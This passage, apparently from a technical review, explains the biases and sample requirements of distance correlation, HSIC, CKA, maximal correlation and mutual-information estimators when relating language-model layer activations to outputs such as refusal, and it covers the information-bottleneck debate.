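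The test is accurate even when the dimensions are fairly small. Zhu, Yao and colleagues found in *Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) that, with vectors of 5 to 30 coordinates, it wrongly rejected independence 5.0 to 6.8 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level. However, the theory assumes that both vectors have many coordinates, so a permutation baseline is safer when comparing a layer with a single logit.

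Self-pairs can also dominate the ordinary score when one input is extreme. According to *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017), a single outlier among 100,000 points can push the distance correlation of independent variables towards 1. One malformed prompt could have this effect if it produced both enormous activations and an enormous logit.

### The same bias in CKA

Centred kernel alignment includes the same self-pairs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for the linear CKA of two unrelated random matrices, with N inputs and with P₁ and P₂ units. It simplifies to

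$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units in the first matrix, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the second matrix grows from 10 units to 250,000. In the paper's simulations, debiased CKA stayed near 0 throughout this range.

The paper then compared two image classifiers with MEG and fMRI recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, but it rose in much the same way after the researchers shuffled which brain response went with which picture, so the rise doesn't by itself show which layers most resemble the brain. The real and shuffled scores were equal for MEG, while the real scores were slightly higher for fMRI. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the real fMRI data and 0 for the real MEG data and all the shuffled data. The correction had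 been available since 2019, but papers continued to report the biased version.

Debiasing of this kind corrects for having a limited number of inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that recording only some of the neurons causes an error in the opposite direction. The denominator of CKA compares each population with itself, so it pairs every recorded neuron with itself and comes out too large. If the researcher records Q_X neurons from one population and Q_Y from the other, debiased CKA is on average about the true value multiplied by

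$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}$$

where γ_X and γ_Y are the participation ratios of the full populations. For example, if both ratios are 300 and the researcher records 200 neurons from each population, two perfectly aligned populations score 0.40. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the products of a neuron with itself, and in simulations it recovered the true value of 1 even from small samples of neurons. Brain researchers need this correction because they can never record every neuron. For artificial networks it matters only when the recorded units stand in for a larger set, such as a random subset of a layer chosen to save memory.

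### A wide layer and a single output

Removing the estimation bias does not make the scores of different layers comparable. In *The affinely invariant distance correlation*, Dueck, Edelmann and colleagues (2012) studied a version of distance correlation that first transforms each vector so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. They proved that if X and Y are jointly normal and the dimension of Y is fixed, the population score tends to 0 as the dimension of X grows, however strongly X and Y are related.

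Their formula gives the rate. If a layer of p independent normal units explains a share ρ² of the variance of a single logit, then for large p

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2\approx\frac{0.89\,\rho^2}{\sqrt p}$$

Even if the layer determines the logit exactly, their unsquared distance correlation is only 0.30 for 100 units, 0.17 for 1,024 and 0.12 for 4,096, while their maximal correlation is 1 in all three cases. A 4,096-unit layer that determines the logit has the same distance correlation with it as a 1,024-unit layer that explains half of the logit's variance.

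The score falls because distances in a wide layer depend on all its directions, while the logit depends on only one. Dueck and colleagues found that, for normal variables, distance correlation cannot exceed 0.825 even between two units and one output. More generally, *Model independent feature attributions* notes that distance correlation can be 1 only if both variables span spaces of the same dimension.

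*An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (2017) points out that the population score can tend to 0 while the sample score tends to 1 when both vectors are high-dimensional but one has far more dimensions than the other. With a single output, the sample score stays low, but the bias can still exceed the signal. By the approximation for linear CKA, a layer of 4,096 unrelated units scores about 0.028 against a single logit with 1,000 inputs. If one of 4,096 independent units copies the logit exactly, the population score is 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

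Dueck and colleagues suggest multiplying the squared score by √p and dividing it by an estimate of a quantity that equals ρ² for a single output. This keeps the score away from 0, but dividing by ρ² also removes the strength of the relation, so the result cannot rank layers. Multiplying by √p alone would preserve the strength, but for normal variables it gives a multiple of ρ², which ordinary linear regression estimates directly.

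### Why nonlinear measures become linear

Zhu and colleagues proved that with long vectors and few samples, distance correlation and HSIC detect little except linear relations. Their proof starts from distance concentration. Let τ_X² be the average squared distance between two activation vectors, and let L be the relative deviation of a particular squared distance from that average:

$$L=\frac{|X-X'|^2-\tau_X^2}{\tau_X^2}$$

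The distance is exactly τ_X√(1 + L). When L is small, the square root is close to a straight line:

$$|X-X'|\approx\tau_X\left(1+\tfrac12L\right)=\frac{\tau_X}{2}+\frac{|X-X'|^2}{2\tau_X}$$

So the distance behaves like a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance. The squared distance equals |X|² + |X′|² − 2X·X′. Double-centring removes the constant and the two terms that depend on only one of the inputs, which leaves −X·X′/τ_X. This is a linear kernel. Doing the same for Y gives

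$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)\approx\frac{1}{\tau_X\tau_Y}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{cov}(x_i,y_j)^2$$

where the sum runs over every pair of one coordinate of X and one of Y. Concentration therefore has nearly the same effect as raising the distances to the power 2, even though the researcher has left the power at 1.

The argument also applies to HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth. All the distances are then close to the bandwidth, so the similarities between different inputs are all close to e^(−1/2), or 0.61. Over such a narrow range, the kernel is also almost linear in the squared distance. After normalisation, squared distance correlation is approximately linear CKA, so the nonlinear measure gives almost the same result as the linear one.

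Zhu and colleagues tested this on data in which every coordinate of Y is the square of the matching coordinate of X, a many-dimensional version of the running example. The table shows how often each permutation test detected the relation with 60 samples at the 5 per cent level:

| Coordinates of X | Dimensions of X and of Y | Distance covariance | HSIC, Gaussian kernel | Sum over coordinate pairs |
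|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Uniform, independent | 30 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Normal, independent | 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Normal, independent | 30 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Normal, correlated | 30 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1 |

In the second row, X completely determines Y, but distance covariance detects the relation hardly more often than chance. The last column gives results for the sum of the distance covariances of all pairs of single coordinates, which detects the relation every time.

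With 30 independent normal coordinates, HSIC detected the relation 78 per cent of the time using a Laplacian kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance instead of its square, compared with 36 per cent using a Gaussian kernel. When both kernels are written as functions of the squared distance, the Laplacian has twice as much curvature relative to its slope at the median bandwidth, so HSIC retains more of the nonlinear relation. With independent uniform coordinates, however, HSIC with the Laplacian kernel detected the relation only 23 per cent of the time.

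### Do a network's activations meet the conditions?

The theorem requires weak dependence among the coordinates, so that L shrinks as the vectors get longer. It also requires variances within fixed bounds, so that a few coordinates cannot dominate the distances. The first condition matters a lot in the simulations, where correlating the coordinates reduces the participation ratio from 30 to about 11 and raises the share of relations that distance covariance detects from 35 to 82 per cent.

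A real layer may be far from meeting these conditions. If a few directions carry most of its variance, distances still vary widely, and distance correlation can detect nonlinear relations along those directions but remains insensitive to them along the many directions with little variance. Rescaling every unit to the same variance, a common first step, can raise the participation ratio and so make the measure closer to linear. The participation ratio of the activations, after any rescaling, is therefore worth computing before interpreting a whole-layer score as nonlinear.

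Zhu and colleagues' result also allows the number of inputs to grow only slowly with the number of units. If each unit depends on only a few neighbours, the square of the number of inputs must be small compared with the number of units. For 4,096 units, that means well under 64 inputs, and studies of language models usually use many more. With enough inputs, a test can detect the small nonlinear remainder, but the score still mostly reflects linear dependence because the same approximation holds for the population value.

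When the output is a single logit, only the activation vector is long, so only the part of the argument about X applies. Distances between activations reduce to dot products, while distances between outputs stay as they are. The score then reflects how each unit's average activation changes with the output. For a yes-or-no output, this is the difference between the layer's average activations on inputs that get a yes and on inputs that get a no.

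The running example shows how much this matters. Take the unit that determines refusal through Y = X² and add 99 independent units with the same distribution that have nothing to do with refusal. Then do the same for the threshold unit, which also determines refusal but has a higher average activation on refused inputs:

| | Squared distance correlation, unit alone | With 99 unrelated units |
|---|---|---|
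| Threshold unit | 0.79 | 0.075 |
| Unit with Y = X² | 0.316 | 0.0002 |

The ratio between the two scores grows from 2.5 to about 400. With 1,000 inputs, the bias-corrected score has a standard deviation of 0.0014 from chance alone, which is too large to detect a true value of 0.0002.

Now suppose that all 100 units behave like the one in the running example. Each is 0 when the model complies and, independently of the others, 1 or −1 when it refuses. The two groups still have equal average activations, but the squared distance correlation is about 0.94. Because all the units become active together, they are strongly dependent, and the distances no longer concentrate. Any two inputs the model complies with are at distance 0, and any two it refuses are about 14 apart. Whether distance correlation detects a nonlinear relation therefore depends on how many units take part in it.

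### Choosing the bandwidth

A bandwidth that works for one unit can make a kernel useless for a whole layer. With p independent units of variance 1 and a Gaussian bandwidth of 1, the typical similarity between two inputs is about e^(−p), which is 0.37 for one unit and 0.00005 for ten. At 110 units, single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 0. The kernel is then *saturated*, and the score contains no information about the relation, as with a very narrow bandwidth on a single unit.

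The median heuristic and the rule that Ma and colleagues used, which scales the bandwidth with the square root of the layer's width, both prevent saturation by keeping the kernel nearly linear over the distances in the data. To respond to nonlinear relations, the kernel would have to change substantially over that narrow range of distances. For 4,096 independent units, squared distances vary by only 2.2 per cent. A Gaussian kernel that changes by a factor of e over that range gives typical similarities of about 10⁻²⁰, compared with 1 for an input paired with itself. Even with the unbiased estimator, a few unusually close pairs of inputs then dominate the score and make it noisy.

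### Which remedies help?

Bias correction keeps unrelated layers from scoring high, but it does not remove the effect of width on the population score or restore the lost sensitivity to nonlinear relations. Both remaining problems come from combining the units into one distance, so the more direct remedy is to measure each unit separately.

Zhu and colleagues compute the distance covariance or HSIC between each coordinate of X and each coordinate of Y, then add up the values. This sum detected every relation in the table above, but it is somewhat less sensitive to linear relations than the joint measure. In one simulation with ten samples and 30 dimensions, each coordinate of Y had a correlation of 0.71 with its counterpart in X. The joint distance covariance detected this relation 94 per cent of the time, the sum of distance covariances 85 per cent, and the sum of Gaussian HSIC values 65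 per cent.

A sum of each unit's dependence with the output cannot detect interactions between units. Suppose two units are each on or off with equal probability, independently of each other, and the model refuses when exactly one of them is on. Refusal is independent of each unit alone, so the population value of the sum is 0, even though the two units together determine whether the model refuses. Zhu and colleagues argue that it makes sense to test for the effects of single units before looking for interactions. They conjecture that, with a fixed number of samples, no test can detect every kind of dependence between long vectors.

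The sum also works poorly when very few units matter, because noise from the others accumulates, and joint scores have the same weakness. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* simulated X and Y with identical first coordinates and irrelevant remaining ones. With 100 samples, distance correlation always detected the relation when there was one coordinate, but only about 30 per cent of the time when there were eight. *High-Dimensional Independence Testing via Maximum and Average Distance Correlations* (2020) proves that when dependent pairs make up a vanishing share of all coordinate pairs, the joint distance correlation and the average over pairs both tend to 0, while the maximum over pairs does not.

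Taking the maximum score over many units requires a stricter threshold than testing a single unit. For 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, dividing the 5 per cent significance level equally among the units and applying Shen and colleagues' test gives a cutoff of about 0.018 for the corrected squared score. The unit in the running example scores 0.316, well above the cutoff. Researchers who rank individual neurons already compute these separate scores, so the problems in this section affect them only if they first combine the neurons into one vector.

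Projecting a layer onto a few directions before measuring helps only if the directions are well chosen. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* describes a test based on random projections whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of samples. But the average distance covariance over all random directions equals the distance covariance of the original variables times a constant that depends only on their dimensions. Random projections therefore save time without restoring sensitivity to nonlinear relations. Principal components keep the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones related to the output.

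A projection learned from the data can find those directions. One can train a probe to predict the output on some of the inputs, then compute the distance correlation between its predictions and the actual outputs on the rest. Both variables are single numbers, so distances do not concentrate and the layer's width no longer lowers the score directly. But the result depends on what the probe can learn. In the running example, a linear probe would miss the relation entirely, while a probe that can compute X² would recover all of it.

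## How many samples are needed?

The number of samples needed depends on the task. A few dozen inputs can reveal a strong relation between one unit and a yes-or-no output, but no realistic number is enough to certify that a layer shares hundreds of bits with a text answer. The theorems in this section assume independent samples, such as prompts drawn at random. Tokens from the same text are not independent.

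### HSIC and distance correlation

Kalinke and Szabó (2024), in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels*, proved that no estimator of the square root of HSIC can converge faster than 1/√n. For any estimator and any sample size n of at least 2, there is a distribution for which

$$P\left(\left|\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}-\text{estimate}\right|\ge\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\right)\ge 0.10$$

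where c depends on the kernel and the dimensions but not on n. The usual estimators already reach this rate, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples, and a cleverer estimator could improve only the constant. The theorem covers Gaussian, Laplacian and similar kernels. It does not cover distance covariance, whose kernel is unbounded.

The version of the proof in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation* (Szabó, 2024) uses two distributions over a pair of normal variables. The variables are independent in the first distribution. In the second, they have a correlation of 1/√n and their means are slightly different from those in the first. A sample of size n cannot reliably distinguish the two distributions, but their values of √HSIC differ by an amount of order 1/√n. Any estimator must therefore have an error of that order on at least one of them. With 10,000 samples, the correlation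 is 0.01.

A fast convergence rate does not guarantee high *power*, the probability of detecting a dependence that exists, because the true value of the dependence measure may still be smaller than the estimation error.

Bias correction does little to help when the measure hardly responds to the relation. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the corrected squared distance correlation must exceed 2.84/n, so a relation has roughly an even chance of detection when n is 2.84 divided by its true score:

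| X (Y is refusal) | True squared distance correlation | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unit with Y = X², alone | 0.316 | 9 |
| Threshold unit with 99 unrelated units | 0.075 | 38 |
| Unit with Y = X² and 99 unrelated units | 0.00019 | 15,000 |

In all three rows X completely determines Y, and the estimates converge at the same rate.

### Maximal correlation

For HGR, the harder task is learning the functions f and g. In *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets*, Huang and Xu measure the error ε roughly as the squared correlation lost by using the learned f instead of the best one. If X has a possible values and Y has b, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of samples exceeds

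$$\frac{4\alpha ab}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{24\,\alpha ab}{\epsilon}+\frac{4\alpha}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac1\delta$$

The constant α depends on the joint distribution. Cutting the error ε to a tenth takes a little over ten times as many samples. An earlier bound grew with 1/ε², which implied 100 times as many. The new result holds only for errors below an unspecified size.

The formula is a better guide to how the required sample size scales than to how many samples are needed. For example, the earlier unit has a refusal probability of 0.2 for half the activations and 0.8 for the other half, so HGR is 0.6. If we sort its activations into 30 equally common bins, α is about 0.73. The formula then gives about 203,000 prompts as the number needed to lose at most 0.01 of the squared correlation of 0.36, with 95 per cent confidence, while a direct calculation for this unit gives about 3,000.

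The learned function can be wrong even when its correlation is nearly right. Huang and Xu show that the squared distance between the learned and true functions, as vectors of length 1, is at most 2ε/(σ₂² − σ₃²). If the two squared singular values are 0.36 and 0.35 and ε is 0.01, this bound is 2, which is no constraint. A plot of f is then unreliable, because another function has almost the same correlation. A yes-or-no output avoids this problem, since it has only one singular value after σ₁.

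Huang and Xu also extend ACE to use extra samples of X without a matching Y. This could help when activations are easy to record but people have to grade each answer. Analyzing a whole layer would still be infeasible, because the number of possible values of X grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Mutual information in many dimensions

The same exponential growth affects mutual information. Abdelaleem and colleagues give a simple argument. Suppose every coordinate of X and Y varies over a range A, and the joint density has no features narrower than a width w. Resolving the density takes about A/w intervals per coordinate, so the number of samples N must satisfy

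$$N\gg\left(\frac{A}{w}\right)^{K_X+K_Y}$$

where K_X and K_Y are the dimensions of X and Y. With only three intervals per coordinate, there are 9 cells for one unit and a logit, 177,147 for ten units and a logit, and more than 10 billion for 20 units and a logit. According to Abdelaleem and colleagues, traditional estimators often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total.

### The log N limit

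High MI is a separate obstacle that arises even between two single variables. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered procedures that turn N samples into a number that is below the true MI with 99 per cent probability, whatever the distribution. They proved that for N of at least 50, with probability at least 96 per cent, any such number is at most

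$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

With 10,000 prompts the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. Certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof relies on the fact that a sample contains little information about rare values. Suppose the model gives a different text answer to each of 10,000 prompts. The number of possible answers might be unlimited, or it might be several billion. The samples would look much the same either way, because repeats would be rare. But in the second case, the entropy of the answer is at most the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and MI cannot exceed that entropy. A lower bound that is valid for every distribution must hold in the second case, so it also has to stay low in the first, where the samples look similar.

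Rare shuffled pairs can dominate the Donsker–Varadhan bound. For critics based on this bound, a related argument gives a limit of ln N, or 9.2 nats with 10,000 samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which had claimed that the number of samples needed grows much more slowly.

These limits do not matter when the output is a refusal or one of a few classes, because the MI is then always far below them. They also restrict only guarantees that hold for every distribution. A researcher who assumes that the variables are jointly normal, for example, can get a higher bound. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the entropy of X and its entropy given Y from the prediction losses of two trained models, then subtracting the second from the first. The difference can be large, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI.

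*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concluded that certifying a lower bound on MI takes a number of samples exponential in the MI. Foresti and colleagues go further and argue that every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution needs exponentially many samples to estimate MI. In their example, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y records which of m equal intervals X falls in. The MI is log m, so seeing every value of Y takes at least m = e^MI samples.

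The example does not prove that every estimator faces this difficulty. Estimators that train a smooth model implicitly assume smoothness, and the number of samples they need can grow more slowly. Foresti and colleagues derive that the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows in proportion to the dimension of X and more slowly than the MI, provided that the learned score does not change too steeply. For one pair of normal variables, however, the steepness grows like e^(2·MI). High MI is therefore easier to estimate when it is spread across many pairs of variables than when it is concentrated in one. The estimate also depends on the variables' separate distributions. At 64 dimensions, transforming normal variables to make each one uniform left the MI unchanged but lowered MINDE-C's estimate from about 100 nats to 50.

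Adding samples can also stop helping while the estimate is still far from the true value. In tests on pairs of one-dimensional variables with true mutual information of up to 10 nats, one version of InfoNCE had an average error of 3.07 nats with 100 samples, 1.20 with 1,000 and 1.07 with 10,000.

### When the shared signal is low-dimensional

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the signal X and Y share, rather than the number of recorded coordinates. In their main test, they drew ten pairs of correlated normal variables with a total MI of 4 bits. They then used a separate random neural network for each side to turn its ten variables into 500. Their procedure recovered nearly all of the 4 bits from only 256 samples.

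They then spread the same 4 bits over more pairs. With 100 pairs, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 pairs the estimate stayed far too low. Their theory for normal variables predicts that the number of samples needed to detect any MI at all grows as

$$\frac{K_Z^2}{I}$$

where K_Z is the number of pairs and I is the total MI. Ten times as many pairs therefore require 100 times as many samples, partly because each pair is more weakly correlated. This is still far better than exponential growth.

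The 256-sample result comes from favourable data, because all the variation in the 500 coordinates came from the ten original variables. A language model's layer also carries much information that is unrelated to any one output. The group's image tests are closer to the language-model case. They paired images of the same handwritten digit, varying the rotation and size of one and adding noise to the other, so the pair shared only the digit's identity, which is 3.3 bits of information. With 16,384 pairs of 784-pixel images, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. The group expects estimates to be too low with fewer than about 4,000 pairs.

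On photographs of ten kinds of object, the estimate from a critic trained from scratch was still rising at about 100,000 samples. With features from a pretrained image classifier, the estimate quickly settled at about 3 bits. The classifier had already learned from far more data which features matter. A language model's layers are also learned features, so estimates from them may need fewer samples than estimates from raw inputs, but these tests did not include language models.

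The procedure has four main steps:

1. Train the critic and compute the MI estimate on both the training data and held-out data after each pass. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, and report the *training* estimate from that point.
2. Repeat with larger critic embeddings (the vectors into which the critic compresses X and Y) until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into 2 equal parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, and compute the average estimate for each split. Plot these averages and the full-data estimate against the number of parts.
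4. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which represents unlimited data, and calculate a confidence interval from the fit. If they do not, report that the estimate has failed.

Step 1 departs from the usual advice to report held-out scores. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the held-out estimate was consistently too low and that the training estimate at its peak was closer to the truth. But the training estimate is not a lower bound, and their justification assumes the critic is already close to the best possible one. Anyone using it to claim a relation exists should also run the same procedure on shuffled outputs.

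The procedure also improves ordinary benchmark results. For two vectors of 50 normal variables with a true MI of 1.62 nats, plain InfoNCE gave 1.40 and the full procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03, using 10,000 samples. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since steps 1 and 3 together train 55 critics for each embedding size. This is practical for a few layers but not for thousands of separate units.

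Gritsai and colleagues found that MIST, the network trained on simulated data sets, needed about half as many samples on average as the next best estimator. KSG was a main baseline in their comparison. One version of MIST also predicts an interval in a single pass, and these intervals were more reliable than those from resampling the data. This reduction in samples may not carry over to a whole layer, which has far more dimensions than the simulated data.

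### A budget for one layer

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 prompts independently, records the activations of a 4,096-unit layer at each prompt's last token, and notes whether the model refuses. This takes one model run per prompt and produces 41 million values, which fill 164 megabytes in single precision.

At a 5 per cent threshold, about 205 of the 4,096 units would pass by chance if none were related to refusal. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of units, which gives 0.000012. Each unit needs at least 81,919 shuffles to reach a p-value that small, or 336 million scores in total. The fast algorithm for distance correlation takes roughly a tenth of a second per score at this sample size, so computing them all would take more than a year on one processor.

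Comparing the real scores with the highest score in each shuffle is much faster, because each shuffle serves all the units and the comparison already corrects for the number of units. With 999 shuffles, it takes under five days. The test by Shen and colleagues needs no shuffles and takes about seven minutes, even with the Bonferroni correction. Using the highest score from each shuffle works best when all units have similar chance scores. Otherwise, the units with the noisiest scores set the cutoff for all the others, so it helps to first rescale each unit's scores by the mean and spread of its own shuffled scores.

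A researcher who wants a list of candidates for further study can use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls this rate by adjusting the p-value cutoff to the number of units that pass. If the rate is set at 5 per cent and 400 of 4,096 units pass, the cutoff for each is 0.05 × 400/4,096, or about 0.005. A few hundred shuffles per unit can produce a p-value that small.

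With the Bonferroni correction, the cutoff for the squared distance correlation is 0.0018. For a unit that is either on or off, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.043 with refusal. A true correlation of 0.057 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing. If the researcher tested only one unit, a true correlation of 0.032 would have the same chance, so correcting for 4,096 tests roughly triples the number of prompts needed to detect a given correlation.

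Ranking units takes many more prompts than detecting them. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of a correlation near 0.3 is about 0.009. If the errors of two units are independent, distinguishing a correlation of 0.30 from one of 0.31 at the 5 per cent level takes about 64,000 prompts. Small differences in rank therefore mean little with 10,000 prompts, even among units that are clearly related to refusal.

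Scoring the whole layer at once is also harder, even when the output is a single number. Suppose the 4,096 units are independent and normally distributed, and a weighted sum of them explains half the variance of a logit. A linear probe fitted to 10,000 prompts by ordinary least squares would have a squared correlation of only about 0.30 with the logit on new prompts, compared with 0.50 for the true weighted sum. The probe does worse because it has to estimate all 4,096 weights from noisy data, even though theשared signal lies along a single direction.

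### Why tokens from one text are not independent samples

Taking 100 tokens from each of 100 texts gives 10,000 samples much faster, but those samples are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and most of their context, so their activations are similar. If the output is whether the model refuses the request, all 100 tokens from a text also have the same value of Y.

For the correlation between a unit and an unrelated output, the effective number of samples is

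$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r_X\,r_Y}$$

where m is the number of tokens per text, and r_X and r_Y are the average correlations between two tokens of the same text in the activation and in the output. If r_X is 0.3 and r_Y is 1, the 10,000 tokens are worth about 326 independent samples. If the activation is also constant within each text, they are worth only 100.

Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the texts and makes the shuffled scores far too small. In the example with r_X = 0.3, about 72 per cent of unrelated units would pass a test at the 5 per cent level. Correcting for 4,096 tests would not fix this, because every p-value would already be wrong. The shuffle should instead move outputs between whole texts, keeping each text's tokens together. Alternatively, the researcher can use one token per text, as in the budget above.

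Held-out data must also come from separate texts. Otherwise a critic can memorise a training text's output and reuse it for held-out tokens from the same text. Nearest-neighbour estimators have a similar problem, since a token's nearest neighbours may come from its own text and share its output for that reason alone. Separate prompts can also be dependent. If 10,000 prompts come from 50 templates with different names filled in, and the template largely determines both the activations and the refusals, the effective number of samples is closer to 50.

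## Can a whole-layer score mean anything when the network is deterministic?

In a deterministic network, each layer determines everything the network computes after it, so the true mutual information between a whole layer and the output is the same at every depth. Published estimates nevertheless rise and fall from layer to layer. Those changes must come from the estimator, added noise, or a restriction on how the method reads the layer.

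### Every layer determines the output

Let T be all the activations through which the rest of the computation passes. In a language model, T is the residual stream (the running vector that each block reads and adds to) at every token position. The output of a single block does not qualify, because information can bypass it. If the model chooses its answer Y without randomness, then Y is a function of T and no uncertainty about it remains once T is known:

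$$I(T;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid T)=H(Y)$$

If a deterministic model refuses two thirds of its inputs, the mutual information between refusal and each layer is 0.918 bits, the entropy of refusal. HGR is 1 at every layer, because the function f can be the rest of the network. If the model samples its answer at random, the mutual information is lower than the entropy but still the same at every layer, because each layer determines the answer's probabilities.

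Distance correlation and HSIC behave differently. Suppose that one layer consists of the unit X from the running example, that the next layer computes X², and that the network refuses when X² is 1:

| Measure of dependence on refusal | First layer (X) | Second layer (X²) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| HGR | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.316 | 1 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.264 | 1 |

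The last two scores rise because they depend on which activations are close together. The second layer groups the inputs by whether the network refuses them, but it contains no more information about refusal than the first.

### The true label and the data-processing inequality

Layers can differ in their information about the *true* label, though only in one direction. If the network computes layer T₂ from layer T₁ alone, the data-processing inequality states that

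$$I(T_2;Y)\le I(T_1;Y)$$

Processing can discard information about Y but cannot create it. In the two-layer example, suppose the network should refuse only when X is 1. The first layer has 0.918 bits of information about the correct decision. The second has only 0.252 bits, because squaring maps both −1 and 1 to 1, and no later layer can recover the lost information.

An estimate of this information that rises with depth must therefore be wrong. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) mentions a study of the image classifier VGG16 in which the estimates satisfied the inequality at all layers but one. Since the inequality is a theorem, that exception is an estimation error.

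In language models, even the information about the true label hardly ever changes. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer with smooth activation functions, randomly initialised and trained by gradient descent, will with probability one give different prompts different final activations at the last token. They also found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models. Quantisation (coarse rounding of the numbers) can break the guarantee, as can giving two tokens identical embeddings.

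If every prompt produces different activations at every layer, each layer's activations identify the prompt and so contain all the information the prompt has about any label. Information is lost only when the model reduces its final activations to an answer. Suppose the prompt determines the correct answer, which is yes for half the prompts, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time whether the correct answer is yes or no. The model's answer has 0.53 bits of information about the correct answer, while every layer has 1 bit.

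Mutual information with the *input* is just as uninformative. For 10,000 distinct and equally common prompts, it is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, at every layer that gives each prompt a different activation. For continuous inputs, such as idealised images, it is typically infinite. If an activation is spread evenly over a range, for example, sorting it into 2 bins gives 1 bit of information about the input, and sorting it into 1,024 bins gives 10 bits. Because the activation contains no noise, finer bins can keep adding information without limit. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) states that with tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU activations, the information is infinite for continuous inputs and a constant independent of the network's weights for discrete inputs.

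### The information-plane dispute

A well-known line of research nevertheless plotted this quantity throughout training. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) placed each layer on an *information plane*, whose axes are the layer's information about the input and about the true label. They trained small tanh networks, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, to classify 4,096 binary patterns. To compute the information, they sorted each neuron's activation into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

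For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss compression, attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replicated the result and then replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression disappeared. They explained the difference with a single hidden neuron that computes tanh(wX) from a normally distributed input X. With 30 bins, the binned information is about 2.6 bits at w = 0.1, because the activations occupy only a few bins near 0. It rises to about 4.9 bits at w = 1, where the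 activations fill the whole range, and drops to about 2.0 bits at w = 10, where most of them are in the two end bins. As w grows further, it approaches 1 bit. The true information is infinite at all these weights. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading into new bins as w grows.

Saxe and colleagues also challenged the rest of the theory. They found similar compression when they trained networks on the whole data set at once, which removes the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Some networks that did not compress still performed well on new data. However, the 2019 paper *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* found compression in networks without saturating activations when the bins adapted to the range of the activations.

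Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained that the binned scores had been tracking how tightly a layer's activations cluster. When training pulls inputs of the same class together, their activations occupy fewer bins and the score falls. To test this, they added a little random noise to every hidden neuron of the original tanh network, which made the true information finite. That information rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered. Constraining the weights to prevent tight clusters removed the compression, and test accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without the constraint.

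The drop in the original plots was therefore a real change in the layers' geometry, but not a loss of information. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of the field, concluded that plots made with different estimators cannot be compared, and that geometric compression seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

### Later attempts with other measures

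*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) returned to the question with a redefined measure. In image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers, this measure showed compression at every depth, while ordinary estimates showed little. The two analyses also used different inputs, because the new measure required first reducing each image to 50 components.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, built the geometric explanation into a theorem. They scale a layer's activation vectors so that the longest has length 1, and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The information about the input that is irrelevant to the label then satisfies

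$$I(T;X)-I(T;Y)\le\frac{V}{2\sigma^2}$$

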